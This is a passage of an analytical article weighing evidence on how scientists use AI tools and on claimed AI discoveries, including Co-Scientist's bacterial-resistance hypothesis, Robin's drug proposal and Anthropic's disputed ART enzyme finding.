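|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Gathering data | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Researchers thus use Claude heavily for analysis and much less for gathering data, which often involves physical work. This fits the bottleneck Codreanu and colleagues describe. Much of what Claude produces for scientists is therefore analysis that someone else could rerun, although the study does not show how often anyone does.

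OpenAI surveyed scientists and Anthropic counted sessions, so their figures for research ideas can differ widely without conflicting. *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's summary of its study, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, while only 4.2% of Claude sessions were about ideas. A scientist who asks for ideas in one session out of 25 counts as a full user in the survey, but only 4% of that scientist's sessions are about ideas. Anthropic also suggests that ideas may come up in sessions it labelled as something else.

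Neither study can show whether AI led to more true conclusions. To find out, researchers would have to follow hypotheses from the AI conversations that produced them through to testing, and compare how often they succeed with how often hypotheses developed without AI do. Chris Liao, one of the authors, told *Nature* that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers. People's estimates of their own productivity are a poor substitute, and Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts them, especially when they come from AI enthusiasts.

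### Who collects the data

All three studies come from companies that sell the AI systems concerned, and employees or contractors did much of the work. Liao is a paid contractor at OpenAI, and his two co-authors work there, one of whom also has a post at Duke University. The three leaders of the Google study work for Google or Google DeepMind, and one also has a post at the University of Chicago. These companies benefit if people believe that AI saves scientists time. They have less to gain from reporting that users spend hours checking its mistakes, so the findings about checking are somewhat easier to believe than the estimates of time saved.

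The companies also control who is in the data. The scientists in OpenAI's data belonged to a programme that gives academics free access to its best models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the company chose the first group by lottery from eligible applicants, but scientists who distrust AI are unlikely to apply. Answering the survey was also voluntary.

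Outsiders cannot check the companies' analysis either. OpenAI used software to sort the messages into categories without anyone reading them all. This protects the scientists' privacy, but 许 reports that critics point out that people could not verify the labels. If the software often mistook a new question for a request to check an answer, the 31.8% figure would be wrong.

As an open alternative, the non-profit institute Ai2 has released more than 250,000 queries to its own research tools, along with records of what users did next. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* explains that these records show which citations users clicked, which sections they opened and which reports they returned to days later. A click on a citation is better evidence of checking than a second message to the model, but it does not show that the person read the paper or compared it with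 the claim.

Some developers are trying to build checking into their tools. Early users of Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers, asked for a "replication" button that would make the system review its own output sceptically. According to The Scientist, the button noticeably improved accuracy. It gathers no new data, so it is closer to the audit agents described earlier than to a replication.

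### Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacteria

Announced discoveries are a different kind of evidence, because each can be traced from a hypothesis to whatever tests followed, but they are a biased sample, since companies rarely announce failures. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have been in areas where verification is fairly quick, such as mathematics and the design of protein binders.

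An announcement of an AI discovery usually makes a claim about nature and a claim about what the AI system can do. An experiment that establishes the first may leave the second open. For example, José Penadés's laboratory had its own evidence for the mechanism in Co-Scientist's hypothesis about antibiotic resistance, so accepting the mechanism did not depend on trusting the system. The laboratory had also settled on its answer before Co-Scientist gave one, which made the case a better test of the system.

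But part of the answer was already public. The pieces of DNA that Penadés studies travel between bacteria in shells of their own, but they need a tail from a virus to get into a new cell. He and his colleagues had published evidence in 2023 that the DNA takes viral tails. They had not published that it can use tails from viruses that infect different species, which explains how the same DNA spreads so widely. Co-Scientist therefore had to add one step to the published work. That step was useful, and experts can miss such a step for years, but finding it is easier than working out the whole mechanism.

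The earlier paper also makes the success weaker evidence of Co-Scientist's ability. If, without the paper, a good system would rank the right mechanism first 60% of the time and a poor one 5% of the time, a success would multiply the odds that the system is good by 12. If the paper raised those chances to 80% and 30%, a success would multiply the odds by less than three. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. To estimate how often Co-Scientist is right, we would also need to know about the other unpublished problems that scientists gave it, including those it got wrong.

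### Drugs that worked in cells

The liver-fibrosis case went further in one respect, because the laboratory tested Co-Scientist's suggestions after it had made them. But luck could easily explain why two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of Gary Peltz's two did. If two of the five drugs were bound to work, and the five had been divided at random, Co-Scientist's three would have included both 30% of the time.

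Vorinostat, one of the two drugs that worked in liver cells, is already approved as a cancer drug, so doctors know a good deal about its side effects. That could let a trial in patients with fibrosis start sooner.

The evidence is similar for Robin, a system of agents from the non-profit FutureHouse. In 2025 FutureHouse reported that Robin had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People ran the experiments and Robin analysed the results. The drug made retinal cells better at clearing debris, which supports the proposed mechanism, but the experiments did not test whether the drug preserves sight.

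### An unusual pattern beside a viral enzyme

Anthropic's largest claim in biology concerns a possible new mechanism. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company announced on 23 September that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

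Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that use RNA as a template for making DNA, and picked out 3,500 systems that looked interesting. They narrowed these to 20 and wrote a report on each. The system that Anthropic announced, which it calls ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase that biologists already knew, a neighbouring gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each unit about 200 DNA letters long.

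Anthropic's scientists then looked for activity in the laboratory and found that the repeats were a template for distinct short RNA molecules when the virus infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The company posted a paper about the work on 11 October.

The announcement combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme | The DNA sequences | Little, since others can look at the same DNA |
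| The virus makes RNA from the repeats | Anthropic's laboratory test | Whether another laboratory finds the same |
| Nobody had noticed the system before | Anthropic's account | A biologist says that he had |
| Claude found it largely by itself | Anthropic's description of the search | How much people contributed |
| The system could be useful for editing genes | Its resemblance to CRISPR | Everything, including what it does |

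The size of the search casts little doubt on the pattern itself. Someone who tests 200,000 possible correlations will find many that arose by chance, but the chance that two random stretches of DNA just 20 letters long are identical is about one in a trillion (1/4²⁰). The size of the search does weaken the inference that the repeats do something important. Copying errors can also produce rows of repeats, so among 200,000 enzymes, a few could have striking repeats nearby that have no function.

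The RNA test makes that explanation less likely. Recul concludes that the repeats are used for something, though nobody knows what. That conclusion goes slightly too far, because cells also make RNA from stretches of DNA with no known function. Distinct short molecules that appear during infection are a promising sign, but researchers could learn more by deleting the repeats and testing whether the virus still infects bacteria as well.

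### The biologist who says he found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that Anthropic's system is "essentially the same finding" as one in his unpublished research. He says he described it in 2022 and shared his data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus*). His private account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. The Irish Times (2026), in an article questioning how independently Claude made the discovery, also reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model.

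Rodríguez Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human guidance than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment on his account, according to Recul.

The repeats are in the viral DNA whoever saw them first, so the dispute matters less to the biological claim than it may seem. If Rodríguez Mestre found them independently, the case for ART is slightly stronger, because two groups noticed the same thing.

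The claim about Claude is much more vulnerable to data leakage. If the model had learned from his drafts, finding the repeats would show that Claude can recognise something from its training data. Published work by him or other biologists could have a weaker version of the same effect by pointing the agents towards this family of enzymes, much as the 2023 paper may have helped Co-Scientist.

Several checks could reduce the uncertainty. Dated copies of his drafts would show what he knew and when. Anthropic could search its training data and the agents' records for his text, preferably with an outside auditor, since outsiders cannot search them on their own. The company could also repeat the search using a model whose training ended before he shared anything. If that model picked out the same repeats, leakage from his account would not be needed to explain the result. If it did not, the older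 model might just be less capable.

The records would also help settle how much people contributed. Anthropic says that its scientists wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, while the agents decided which candidates looked interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and says such systems do laborious work well when experts direct them. The agents did more of the thinking if the prompt asked only for anything unusual than if it told them to look for repeats near reverse transcriptases. Readers could judge this from the full prompt, the 20 reports and an account of how ART was chosen for announcement.

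### Whether a pattern is a discovery

Many biologists object to the announcement for another reason. MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), the Japanese version of an article by James O'Donnell, explains that the agents found repeats around an enzyme biologists already knew, not a new enzyme. A widely shared post by one biologist argued that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results do not show gene editing or how the system works.

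Other scientists are more favourable. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and thinks it deserves further study. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considers it a real change that agents can take a broad instruction and identify on their own what matters in the data, though he adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

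Anthropic defends the importance of patterns by pointing out that CRISPR also began as an unusual repeat. Researchers in Japan noticed the repeats in 1987, but no one knew what they were for. In 2005 several groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a defence against infection. Researchers confirmed this in 2007 by adding a piece of viral DNA between the repeats and showing that the bacteria became resistant to that virus. The gene-editing tool followed in 2012. The 1987 observation was correct and worth publishing, but nobody could have inferred gene editing from it, and biologists remember it because of what others found over the next 25 years.

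Whether ART counts as a discovery depends partly on how the word is used. An uncatalogued pattern can be a discovery in the modest sense that it is true and nobody had reported it. It is not yet a principle, because it does not let biologists predict what the system will do in another virus. Knowing the mechanism would let them do that, but finding it would require experiments like those that established CRISPR's function.

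The 2005 step suggests that some of the next work could be cheap. Agents could compare the ART repeats with known viral and bacterial DNA, look for a match that hints at a function, and predict what would happen to an infected cell if the repeats had that function. Someone would still have to infect cells to test the prediction.
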